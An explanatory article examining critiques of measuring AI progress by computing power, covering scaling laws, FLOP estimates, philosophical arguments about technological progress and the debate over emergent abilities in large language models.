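# Critiques of equating AI progress with computing power

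## What it means to equate AI progress with computing power

Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation that an artificial intelligence (AI) system uses. Since about 2012, AI companies have greatly increased the compute their systems use, and the systems have become far more capable. Many people who forecast, fund or regulate AI therefore measure the field's progress by growth in compute, and some treat that growth as the cause of the progress. Critics object that this leaves out how people design the systems, what the systems can do and how people use them. Some argue that no single quantity could measure progress in any technology.

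The compute-centred view has serious defenders. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Others have since built the idea into equations. A detailed example is *GATE* (2025), a simulation of the world economy by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In the simulation, spending on compute raises the share of human work that AI can do, this automation raises economic output, and part of that output buys more compute. The simulation represents AI through "effective compute", which is raw compute multiplied by a factor for better software. Epoch AI calls this the key input to AI development and a "sufficient statistic" for AI capabilities, a statistical term for a number that keeps all the relevant information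 in a larger body of data.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth in compute used to train the largest models at about fivefold a year. It says in one place that this compute could grow another 125-fold by 2030, and in another place roughly 3,000-fold. The gap probably comes from counting a different number of years, since fivefold annual growth comes to 125-fold after three years and 3,125-fold after five.

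### How to count calculation

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP counts the total work done, so it differs from FLOP per second, which is a speed, though specialists sometimes mix the two up (a footnote in *GATE* does). The H100, a chip that many companies have used for AI, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, or some 3 × 10^22 in a year. The largest training runs now probably exceed 10^26 FLOP, which would take a single H100 more than 3,000 years at full speed.

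Developers use compute at two stages. Training compute goes into making a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits a large body of examples. Inference compute goes into running the finished model. Training is needed only once, since anyone who has the finished parameters can copy them, but every use of the model requires more inference compute.

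Training compute and inference compute can partly substitute for each other. A model with more inference compute can write out intermediate steps, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Epoch AI assumes by default that a hundredfold increase in inference compute extends a model's abilities about as far as a tenfold increase in training compute, and that this substitution stops working after a few factors of ten. The phrase "the compute behind this model" is therefore ambiguous, because two people can run the same model with very different amounts of inference compute and get different results.

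For training there is a standard estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

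The formula covers one training run and leaves out experiments, abandoned attempts and all later use. The omission may be large. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development, of which the final training run is only a part.

### What a scaling law predicts

Much of the confidence in compute comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs and then use to predict a model's error. For a language model the error, or "loss", measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text that it has not seen. One common form is:

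L = E + A · C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is training compute. E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict perfectly what a writer will write next. The rest of the loss, A · C^(−a), is the reducible error. Researchers find E, A and a by fitting the curve to their data.

How much the reducible error falls as compute grows depends on the exponent a, which is small. If a = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. Halving the reducible error takes k times the compute, where k^(−0.05) = 1/2, so k = 2^20, or about a million. With compute growing fivefold a year, the reducible error would shrink by roughly 8 per cent a year and take between eight and nine years to halve.

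In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord worked from a curve relating loss to compute that OpenAI researchers published in 2020. The curve has an exponent of 0.050 and no minimum loss above zero, so a millionfold increase in compute halves the loss, from 6 to 3. If accuracy is defined as the reciprocal of loss, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if its compute requirements grew that fast. Ord also pointed out that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, three successive OpenAI language models, each used about 70 times as much compute as the one before. Each model was clearly better than the last, but in most fields people would expect a clear improvement after multiplying their resources by 70.

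A floor changes the sums. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 3 and half of it is floor. A millionfold increase at the same exponent then halves only the other 1.5, and the total falls to 2.25. (A curve with a floor will usually have a larger exponent than a curve without one fitted to the same data, so 0.05 serves here only to show how the arithmetic goes.)

Ord argues that the laboratories spent so much on scaling because they had a lot of room to spend more and the possible rewards were vast. A rich company could afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it. The returns need not follow the loss, either, since a small fall in error could make a system far more useful. He called the scaling laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling". Because the scaling is poor, a chart of compute rising fivefold a year exaggerates how fast the models improve, but a planner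 who knows next year's compute can still roughly estimate next year's loss.

### Technocentrism

Some of the critics' vocabulary dates from the 1980s, when Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped to create LOGO, a programming language for children, coined the word "technocentrism". He adapted it from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who described young children as egocentric, meaning that they have trouble understanding anything independently of themselves, not that they are selfish. In *Computer Criticism vs. Technocentric Thinking*, Papert (1987) argued that adults give a technical object the same central place when they ask "does LOGO work?" or "what is the effect of the computer on cognitive development?" In a talk in Sofia the same year, he called technocentrism "the fallacy of referring all questions to the technology" (printed as Papert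 (1990), *A Critique of Technocentrism in Thinking About the School of the Future*).

Papert was responding to a magazine report that LOGO had failed to deliver its promised benefits. Researchers had compared children who had been taught LOGO with children who had not, and found no benefit on two planning tasks. Papert accepted such experiments in principle and cited one that had favoured LOGO, but he objected to treating a negative result as a fact about LOGO, as if it were a drug with a fixed effect. He asked whether wood produces good houses, and whether a wooden house that falls down shows that it does not. Everybody can see that these questions leave out the carpenter, but he thought people miss the same kind of omission when they ask about computers.

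Papert then described two schools. At a public school in New York, a science teacher named George Franz challenged his students to build anything that could measure time. Some used running sand, some built pendulums and some wrote clocks as LOGO programs. The computer was one material among many in a room that also held string, wax and hamsters. At the other school, which Papert left unnamed, students sat in a computer room and learned LOGO commands in a fixed order. They sat with their backs to the teacher's station and had to turn away from their screens whenever the teacher called for attention. Franz wanted his students to inquire for themselves, while the other school wanted an orderly syllabus, and LOGO reinforced each school's approach. Papert allowed that a test might detect some very general effect common to both schools, but he thought it would miss what mattered to either.

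Papert used the word "technocentric" when writing about computers in schools, and it only partly fits compute in AI. "What will ten times more compute do?" resembles his question about whether wood produces good houses, because it leaves out the researchers who design the system, the people who produce its data and the people who use it. But scaling laws come fairly close to predicting a model's loss from its compute, while no formula predicts the quality of a house from the weight of its timber. The comparison is most convincing for questions about use, like Papert's, and least convincing for questions about a model's score on a fixed test. Papert also warned that a question that sounds technocentric may be innocent shorthand, and that one has to examine the argument behind it before judging it.

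### Four claims about compute

Disputes about compute often remain unresolved because one side defends a modest claim while the other attacks a stronger one. People make at least four different claims, which need separate names.

The proxy claim is that compute is a usable indicator of AI progress. Laws that impose duties on the developer of any model trained with more than a set number of FLOP rely on this claim. A legislator can support such a threshold without believing that compute causes progress, as long as the models above it are mostly the ones that deserve a closer look.

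The driver claim goes further and says that growth in compute is the main cause of AI progress. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) defend a version of it in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They estimated training compute for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using the 6 × N × D formula, and compared it with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences among the best-scoring, or frontier, models to training compute, but compute explains only 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Support for the driver claim therefore depends heavily on which models are compared. The estimate also comes from a regression, which can show that compute and scores are correlated after controlling for a model's developer and release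 period, but cannot by itself prove that one caused the other.

The sufficiency claim holds that more compute, with present methods, will be enough to reach any ability of interest. *GATE* comes close to this with its setting for the amount of effective compute at which AI can do every task in the economy. The default is 10^36.5 FLOP, more than 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of the simulation. The share of tasks that AI can do stays at 10 per cent until compute passes a threshold. After that, on the default settings, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points until the share reaches 100 per cent. Epoch AI treats the amount needed for all tasks as highly uncertain and lets users set it anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP.

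Referring to "effective" compute makes the claim weaker than it appears, because part of the increase can come from better software. It also makes the claim harder to test. If every improvement in method counts as extra effective compute, the claim that effective compute drives progress risks becoming true by definition. Epoch AI concedes part of this. Its single number doesn't show whether a method achieves an existing ability with less compute or makes a new ability possible, and the simulation leaves out the supply of data.

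Finally, the identity claim is that AI progress is nothing other than growth in compute. Few people assert this outright. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came close in *Three Observations* (2025), where he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", but even he included data among those resources. His next observation is also hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the claim. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, while Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, is a doubling every eighteen months. If a given level of intelligence always took the same amount of compute, its price would fall about as fast as the price of compute, unless sellers were also cutting their margins.

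None of the first three claims implies either of the others. Compute could be a good proxy without being the main driver, for instance if the companies with the most chips also hire the best researchers. It could have driven most of the progress so far and still be insufficient, if the supply of good training data runs out. It could also be sufficient without having been the main driver, if researchers had kept finding ways to get the same abilities with less compute.

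A critique that refutes one claim may therefore leave the others intact. Bengio and colleagues note, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed the earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. If so, progress is not identical to growth in training compute, and ranking the two models by training FLOP would put them in the wrong order. But a single pair of models provides very little evidence about what drove the gains of the past decade, and none about how much more progress additional compute could bring.

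## Philosophical arguments that technological progress is not a single quantity

Philosophers were arguing about technological progress long before AI companies counted FLOP, and most of their arguments concern machines in general. Three of these arguments bear on compute. The first is that whether a change counts as progress depends on what people want the technology for. The second starts from the fact that progress changes the problems people are trying to solve, and the third from the lack of a common unit for the things people value. If any of these arguments works against compute, it probably also works against test scores, revenue and other single measures of AI progress.

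### Progress relative to purposes

The argument from purposes runs as follows:

1. A change in a technology is progress only if the technology then serves some purpose better.
2. People have many purposes, and what counts as serving them better differs between technologies and between users.
3. No single quantity rises and falls with success at all of these purposes.
4. Therefore no single quantity measures technological progress in general.

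The philosopher Henryk Skolimowski gave an early version of this argument in *The Structure of Thinking in Technology* (1966). He thought that technologists try to make objects of a given kind more effectively, and that effectiveness means something different in each branch of engineering. Surveyors look for accuracy, civil engineers for durability and mechanical engineers for efficiency. In *The social character of technological problems*, a reply first published alongside Skolimowski's paper, Jarvie (1986) instead took him to mean that technology has the single aim of efficiency, just as science has the single aim of truth. The two readings are compatible if "efficiency" is a general word for doing well by the standard of one's own branch. But those standards still have no common unit, so nobody can say how many extra years of life in a bridge are worth one millimetre less error in a survey.

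Ilkka Niiniluoto built on Skolimowski's idea in *Remarks on technological progress* (1984). He allowed that people can speak of progress without ambiguity if they agree on what they value in a tractor, a locomotive or a computer, and on how much weight to give each quality. When two groups disagree about the weights, such as how much environmental harm matters, he thought their verdicts become incommensurable, meaning that no common standard can settle which is right. The case where people agree limits premise 2, because a single number may be a good measure of one technology with one agreed purpose, such as a program that only has to win at chess.

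AI systems rarely have one agreed purpose, and they usually affect more than one group of people. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of automated telephone services. Companies that replaced staff with phone menus and voice recognition reduced their labour costs, but their customers lost time and got frustrated, so whether the change was progress depends on which group is asked.

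Quintanilla (1998), in *Technical Systems and Technical Progress*, tried to rescue an objective measure. He treats a machine, its materials and its user as one "technical system". Let O be the set of results that the user intends and R the set of results that actually occur. Then:

Effectiveness = |O ∩ R| / |O|

Efficiency = |O ∩ R| / |O ∪ R|

The bars count the members of a set. O ∩ R contains the intended results that occur, and O ∪ R contains every result that the user intends or the system produces. In an invented example, a washing machine has five intended results. One model achieves four of them and has one unwanted result, noise, so its effectiveness is 4/5 and its efficiency is 4/6. A second model achieves all five but has five unwanted results, such as shrunken wool and a wet floor, so its effectiveness is 5/5 but its efficiency is only 5/10. Quintanilla gives killing flies with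 sledgehammers as an example of great effectiveness with low efficiency.

The formula lets two users agree on what a machine does even if they disagree about which results matter most. But the answer depends on how people divide up the results. If someone lists the noise as three unwanted results (a rattle, a hum and a thump), the first machine's efficiency drops to 4/8 and the two machines tie, though neither has changed. Weighting the results by importance would prevent this, but the weights would bring back the personal judgements that Quintanilla hoped to leave out. He also concedes that choosing objectives raises questions of value, and he adds innovation, the extension of technology to new parts of the world, as another dimension of progress. He thinks some function could combine efficiency with innovation but doesn't supply one.

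Philosophers of science have faced a similar difficulty. Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan judged scientific progress by the problems scientists solve, not by how close their theories come to the truth. *A New Functional Approach to Scientific Progress* (Shan, 2019) explains that Kuhn looked at how effectively and efficiently a scientific community solves new problems. Laudan favoured theories that solve many important problems and create few anomalies and conceptual difficulties. By that standard, a theory with 50 solved problems and 10 difficulties is better than one with 10 solved problems and 50 difficulties. Closer cases are harder to judge because problems differ in importance and Laudan had no clear way to weigh them.

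Shan himself proposes that science progresses when scientists find more useful ways of defining and solving problems. He calls such a way useful if other people can repeat it and it gives them a reliable framework for solving and raising further problems across different fields. Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas qualify, although biologists largely overlooked them until 1900. Shan uses "more useful" to describe quality, so he does not need to count problems, but he does not give a scale of usefulness either.

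To apply to technology, these accounts must specify whose problems count, because scientists mostly choose their own problems, while the problems of technology belong largely to its users. They must include costs, because a solution that nobody can afford leaves a practical problem unsolved. They must also allow one improved tool to count as progress. Shan (2022), in *The Functional Approach*, notes that on the older functional accounts Galileo's better telescope was not itself progressive and could only contribute to a progressive body of research.

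The philosopher Alexander Bird objected to Kuhn and Laudan by imagining scientists who accumulate solutions that all follow from a false theory, which he denied would be progress. This objection is much weaker when applied to technology, since a bridge that stands up is useful even if its builders had a false theory of materials.

Premise 3 is the weakest part of the argument from purposes. A number can track a quality without being identical to it. For example, a doctor can roughly guess a child's age from their height until the child stops growing. Similarly, if systems with more compute served most purposes better, compute would track progress even though progress consisted in something else. This relationship might also hold only over a limited range, and people would have to find the limit by observation.

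### Problems and standards that change

A number that tracks progress this year might fail to track it later, because people's aims can change as the technology develops:

1. Technological progress often changes the problems people are trying to solve, and with them the standards for a good solution.
2. A quantity can measure progress across such a change only if it matters in the same way before and after.
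3. No quantity matters in the same way through every such change.
4. Therefore no single quantity measures technological progress over the long run.

Rahel Jaeggi, a philosopher at Humboldt University in Berlin, defends a view close to premise 1. In *Précis*, a summary of her theory of progress, Jaeggi (2025) argues that it is misleading to picture technological progress as a hike, which can be measured by the distance left to the summit. The person who developed the first punch-card systems was not aiming at the laptop, and people who stopped eating raw meat did not have sous-vide cooking in mind. They solved the problems they faced, and the solutions led to new problems. Progress in this sense accumulates, but not like water in a glass, because "it's the glass itself that changes in the process".

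Jaeggi is mainly concerned with societies. She distinguishes a famine from a society's inability to respond to it. If droughts keep returning and people still build no storage facilities, something in their institutions is preventing them from learning. For Jaeggi, social progress consists in overcoming such obstacles, which one good harvest would not do, even though it would end the famine.

In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon described a qualitative change in machines that he called "concretization", a process in which parts come to serve several functions at once. In early petrol engines, metal fins on the cylinder head served only to cool it. In later engines the fins also acted as ribs that stopped the head from bending under pressure, so the metal could be thinner. This process can change how the parts work together without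 changing their number or the engine's power. DeepMind's Go-playing programs are a plausible parallel. The original AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, while its successor AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both.

The problems that AI research tries to solve also change. David Chapman, a former AI researcher, argues in *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, an essay on his website Meaningness, that much of the work resembles architectural design more than engineering. Engineers start from a well-specified problem, but nobody can define an ideal translation from Chinese into English. A researcher working on a translation program therefore builds a rough version, looks at what it gets right and wrong, and revises their idea of what translation involves. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, a position paper by Lotfi, Iranmanesh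 and colleagues, describes a larger shift in the field, which used to ask whether machines could behave intelligently and now also asks whether they can do so while remaining aligned (pursuing the aims that people intend), interpretable and safe. Lotfi and colleagues worry that a field which selects ideas by their benchmark scores will discard some that would have proved important for another purpose.

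Progress can be measured even if it has no final goal. Quintanilla distinguishes progress towards a limit from progress that only accumulates, and a quantity can keep rising without approaching any limit. Jaeggi does not deny that some progress is easy to count. One of her first examples is that her laptop has far more computing power than the Apollo 11 guidance computer. But she rejects the idea that progress as a whole consists of such gains.

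The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which has some support from the history of compute. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compared twenty published systems for playing Atari video games, a common test of learning programs in the 2010s. Researchers at first paid little attention to how much compute their systems needed, but later became more concerned with reducing it.

Jaeggi's account fits less well with what AI forecasters mean by progress. She imagines waking up one morning able to fly, and says it would be strange to call this progress in her flying skills, because she would hardly have learned anything overnight. If a company trained an existing design with a hundred times more compute, changed nothing else and got a much better model, it would be doubtful by Jaeggi's standard whether the company had progressed. But its customers would have a better model, and a forecaster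 predicting what AI systems will be able to do would be right to count it as progress. The two views are compatible because Jaeggi and the forecaster use "progress" to mean different things.

A further, practical objection to doing without a measure is that claims of progress become hard to check. The claim that a field has advanced because it now asks better questions, for example, is difficult to disprove. Jaeggi does offer criteria, such as whether people have gained a more comprehensive understanding of their situation, but two observers could apply them to the same ten years of AI research and reach opposite verdicts. In a cautionary case Chapman describes, mainstream AI research from the 1950s to the 1980s produced interesting explanations of knowledge and reasoning that researchers did not test hard for decades. When they did, he writes, nearly all of the explanations turned out to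 be false. Despite their criticisms of existing benchmarks, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues ask for "more and better measurement".

### Dimensions without a common unit

Even at one moment, with every problem fixed, people value several things in an AI system. This leads to the argument that concerns AI most directly:

1. AI systems differ in many respects that people care about.
2. If each of two systems is better in some respect, ranking them requires a rate of exchange between the respects.
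3. No rate of exchange is right for everybody.
4. Therefore no single ranking of AI systems, and no single quantity that would produce one, is right for everybody.

For premise 1, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues consider a system's performance alongside eight resources it may need: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human intervention, computation, communication networks and calendar time. A revised version of the paper, *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI*, adds model size and energy use, making compute one of ten resources. If two systems are otherwise equal, the one that uses less compute is better, whereas people who measure progress by growth in compute count an increase as progress.

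Chapman lists criteria that AI has borrowed from six fields. Scientists value new truths and explanations, engineers value practical solutions within stated limits, and mathematicians value proofs. However, a proof that a program will eventually find the right answer is of little use to AI if an enormous computer would still be far from it after a trillion years. AI researchers take their sense of which questions are interesting from philosophy. Good design produces things that people find both useful and impressive, and spectacle excites an audience and moves it to act.

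One system can do very well by some of these criteria and badly by others. In 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU gave an impressive demonstration in which it appeared to understand English, but by 1986 Winograd had concluded that it didn't really understand it. Chapman calls the six criteria incommensurable, but he thinks people can still give good reasons for weighting some more heavily.

A small example shows how much the weights can matter. Both systems and all the prices are invented.

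| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 90% |
| Training examples needed | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Human labour | 500 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Training compute | 10^23 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |

A is more accurate and needs less labour, while B needs less data and less compute. Suppose labour costs $50 an hour, 10^22 FLOP cost $10,000, and each percentage point of accuracy is worth $50,000 to the buyer. A web company can collect training examples for one cent each. It would pay $135,000 for A ($10,000 for data, $25,000 for labour and $100,000 for compute) and $112,000 for B. A costs $23,000 more, but its four extra points of accuracy are worth $200,000, so the company should choose A.

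A hospital places the same value on accuracy and pays the same prices for labour and compute, but each example costs it a dollar because staff must ask for consent and remove patients' names. For the hospital, A costs $1,125,000 and B costs $310,000. A's extra accuracy is worth only $200,000, so the hospital should choose B. B becomes the better choice once an example costs more than about 23 cents. Neither buyer is mistaken, and neither could choose between A and B just by knowing that A used ten times as much compute.

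Martínez-Plumed and colleagues still combine performance and costs into a single score for one user with consistent preferences, using a formula called a utility function. In the simplest case, the score is the value of the performance minus the cost of each resource, which is how the web company and the hospital made their choices. Another user may need a different formula.

Some comparisons between systems don't require any weights. One system dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The systems that no other system dominates form the Pareto frontier, and a new system is an advance if it extends the frontier in a direction that somebody values. If System C is as accurate as B and needs the same data and labour but only half the compute, every buyer who pays for compute should prefer C, however they weigh the other factors.

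Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compared Go programs by playing strength, compute and how much they relied on human players. AlphaGo Zero dominated the earliest version, AlphaGo Fan, because it played better, used less compute and learned without human games. AlphaZero, a later program, was not on the frontier, yet people regarded it as a breakthrough because it could also play chess and shogi. The comparison did not measure that generality. Any list of dimensions can leave out one that matters, so even a finding that one program dominates another is provisional.

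Price indices are the obvious objection to premise 3. A consumer price index combines bread, rent and bus fares into one number that governments and employers use. This is possible because all these goods have prices and statisticians can weight each one by how much households are observed to spend on it. They can also adjust prices for improvements in the product. The result still depends on whose spending supplies the weights. If rents rise faster than other prices, a household that rents faces more inflation than one that owns its home, and the official index may not exactly match either household's inflation.

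An index of AI progress is possible, and it could be useful even if it isn't right for everybody. It would work best for resources that people buy, such as compute, labour and energy, because their prices can serve as weights. Explanations, generality and a customer's frustration with a phone menu have no market price, so someone would have to choose their weights.

Another way to get a single number is to combine many benchmarks statistically and infer one underlying level of ability. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that the faults of individual benchmarks would cancel out. Many benchmarks resemble one another, so twenty that show the same trend might amount to something like three independent pieces of evidence. Better benchmarks could reduce this sampling problem, but they would not determine how much a hospital should care about the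 price of data.

### Which of the four claims the arguments reach

System C is enough to refute the identity claim, that AI progress is nothing other than growth in compute. C is better than B for everyone who pays for compute, and it uses half as much, so under the identity claim the move from B to C would be a decline. A defender could count C's better method as extra "effective compute", or simply define AI progress as growth in compute, but either response risks making the claim true by definition.

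The claim that compute is a proxy for progress holds up better against these arguments. The choice of weights matters only when systems have different strengths. If models with more compute were better in every respect that people care about, all sensible weights would produce the same ranking, and compute would be a good indicator of progress even though progress has many dimensions. The philosophical arguments suggest that compute is likely to be least reliable as an indicator when developers try to use less of it, when users differ greatly in what they need, and when people begin to ask for something new.

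These arguments mostly do not refute the sufficiency claim. Someone can accept that AI abilities are many and varied and still believe that more compute, with present methods, will produce all of them. Changing standards do make the claim harder to test, since nobody can list in advance every ability that people will care about.

Compute could be the main driver of AI progress even if progress is not a single quantity, because one cause can have many kinds of effect. Rain makes plants taller, heavier and greener, and a gardener can call it the main cause of all three without combining height, weight and colour into one score. Whether compute has had a comparable role in AI is an empirical question. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) concludes from a quantitative analysis that Moore's law has been the dominant factor, though in a more complicated way than people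 usually assume, and with a contribution from human intelligence. It also says that earlier research lacked a satisfactory measure of overall AI progress. Any such estimate depends on the measure chosen, and compute's estimated contribution could be larger or smaller under a different one.

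## Whether more compute brings new kinds of ability

Defenders of the compute-centred view can answer that a model with a hundred times more compute may be able to do things its predecessor could not do at all, even if nobody designed those abilities. If that happens regularly, compute produces much of the qualitative change that critics say a focus on compute leaves out.

### The scaling hypothesis

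Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, made this case in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in text, yet people could get it to do a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, by putting a few examples in the prompt (the text a user gives the model). Gwern's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge, because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on varied data.

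Gwern based his argument on what a model must learn to predict text. He measured error in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A program that guesses at random needs eight bits. Learning how often each letter and space occurs brings this down to about five, and learning to spell brings it to three or four. At about two bits, the sentences start to make sense. After that, the gains are tiny. For example, a model that always refers to Janelle as "she" beats one that picks "he" or "she" at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. Gwern estimated human performance at about 0.7 bits, and argued that a model could only close the remaining gap by learning about causes, common sense and other people's intentions.

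The same argument suggests why an ability might appear suddenly. A network can store the answers to thousands of sums in less space than a general method of addition would take. But the list grows with every new sum in the training text, while the method stays the same size. With enough text and training, the method needs less space than the list to reduce error by the same amount, and the network may switch to it.

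Gwern admitted that this could fail in practice. Subtle skills might take more text than exists, or a network might use up its capacity on superficial facts. He thought GPT-3 had made these worries less plausible. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, his 2022 follow-up, he added that a language model memorises an enormous number of facts before it learns to reason, because facts help it predict far more words than reasoning does. If so, the compute needed for an ability also depends on the training text, and a model trained on text with more reasoning in it should learn to reason with less compute.

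### Abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend of the smaller models. The paper collects dozens of apparent examples, in which scores stay near the level of random guessing until compute reaches some threshold and then rise well above that level.

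One test asks models to add and subtract three-digit numbers and to multiply two-digit numbers. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero even as their training compute grew by several factors of ten. Scores then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, in a version with 13 billion parameters. Scores for LaMDA, a family of Google models, did not rise until about 10^23 FLOP. *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that the largest GPT-3 did worse on longer sums. When its prompt included examples, it got 80.4 per cent of three-digit additions right, but 25.5 per cent of four-digit additions and 9.3 per cent of five-digit ones.

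Another of their examples gives reason to doubt confident claims that scale cannot produce a given ability. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, includes a question about "outfitter" in a sentence about a safari and another about a walking holiday. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. According to Wei and colleagues, its developers thought the design might be at fault and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which kept the one-directional design, beat chance after training with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly eight times as much as GPT-3.

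But PaLM also provided evidence that abilities depend on more than compute. A smaller version, with 62 billion parameters, beat chance on 14 tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models were close to guessing, even though it used slightly less training compute than GPT-3 (2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 3.1 × 10^23). Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM had better training data and a better design, though nobody had tested each difference separately. They conclude that scale is not the only factor, and that researchers can often reduce the scale needed for an ability once they know it is possible.

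### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens. If mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is:

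Accuracy = p^L

A steady rise in p can then produce a steep rise in accuracy. The table applies the formula to a task with ten steps.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Answers with every step right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

A researcher who counts wrong steps sees steady improvement from the first row to the last, while one who gives credit only for perfect answers sees almost none at first and then a surge. Small tests make the improvement look even more sudden. At a per-step accuracy of 0.50, a model would get about one answer in a thousand right, so it would most likely score zero on a 200-question test and appear to lack the ability.

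Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 and its relatives on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on long answers jumped as the models grew, but the same outputs improved smoothly when the researchers counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer. More test questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. The researchers also trained simple networks to reconstruct photographs, a task where nobody had reported sudden abilities, and deliberately made one appear by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

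Schaeffer and colleagues also examined earlier claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Over 92 per cent of the claimed abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match with the correct text and the other giving either full credit or none for a multiple-choice answer. This percentage is weaker evidence if BIG-Bench also uses those two rules most often. The stronger evidence is that LaMDA's jumps in performance on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers scored the probability it gave to the right option.

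The formula is only an approximation, as they acknowledge. If GPT-3 had got 93 per cent of digits right regardless of length, it would have scored about 80 per cent on three-digit answers and 70 per cent on five-digit answers. Its actual score on five-digit addition was 9.3 per cent, so individual digits must also have been harder to get right in longer sums.

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that bigger models do perform better. He objected to the claim that their abilities arrive suddenly and unpredictably.

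### Sudden usefulness

People who use a model often need the whole answer to be right. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number will not reach the right account, and a program with one serious error may not run. For such tasks, the last column of the table is a fair measure of usefulness, and a jump in the score is a real jump in what the model can do for people. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute depends partly on what a score means for mastery of the task, and not only on the score's mathematical form.

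How sudden the gain feels also depends on who checks the work. An accountant who can spot and correct a wrong step in a few seconds may find a model useful even if it gets one step in ten wrong. Someone who cannot find the mistake would have to wait for a much better model.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) scored models on two large sets of exam-style questions, MMLU and C-Eval, using two continuous measures. One was the probability a model gave to the right answer, and the other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. Both improved noticeably only after the model's training loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025)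 reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length, in small models, so sudden change may not require a very large one.

Du and colleagues therefore define an emergent ability by loss instead of size, as one that appears only in models with lower loss. This makes compute one of several ways to reach an ability, since better data or a better design can also reduce loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

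### Whether the hypothesis can be tested

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims that people call "the scaling hypothesis". Their weak version is that a model's error on new data falls with compute along a power law, the kind of curve used in scaling laws. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. (Gwern uses "weak scaling hypothesis" for something else, the view he attributes to DeepMind that researchers must still invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one.)

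The weak version is easy to test, because it is false if the error stops falling as researchers keep adding compute. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find it uninteresting by itself, because people care about lower error only if it brings better abilities. They argue that the strong version cannot be tested in its present form. It does not say which abilities will appear or when, so if a new model has no new abilities, a defender can always say that the next one will.

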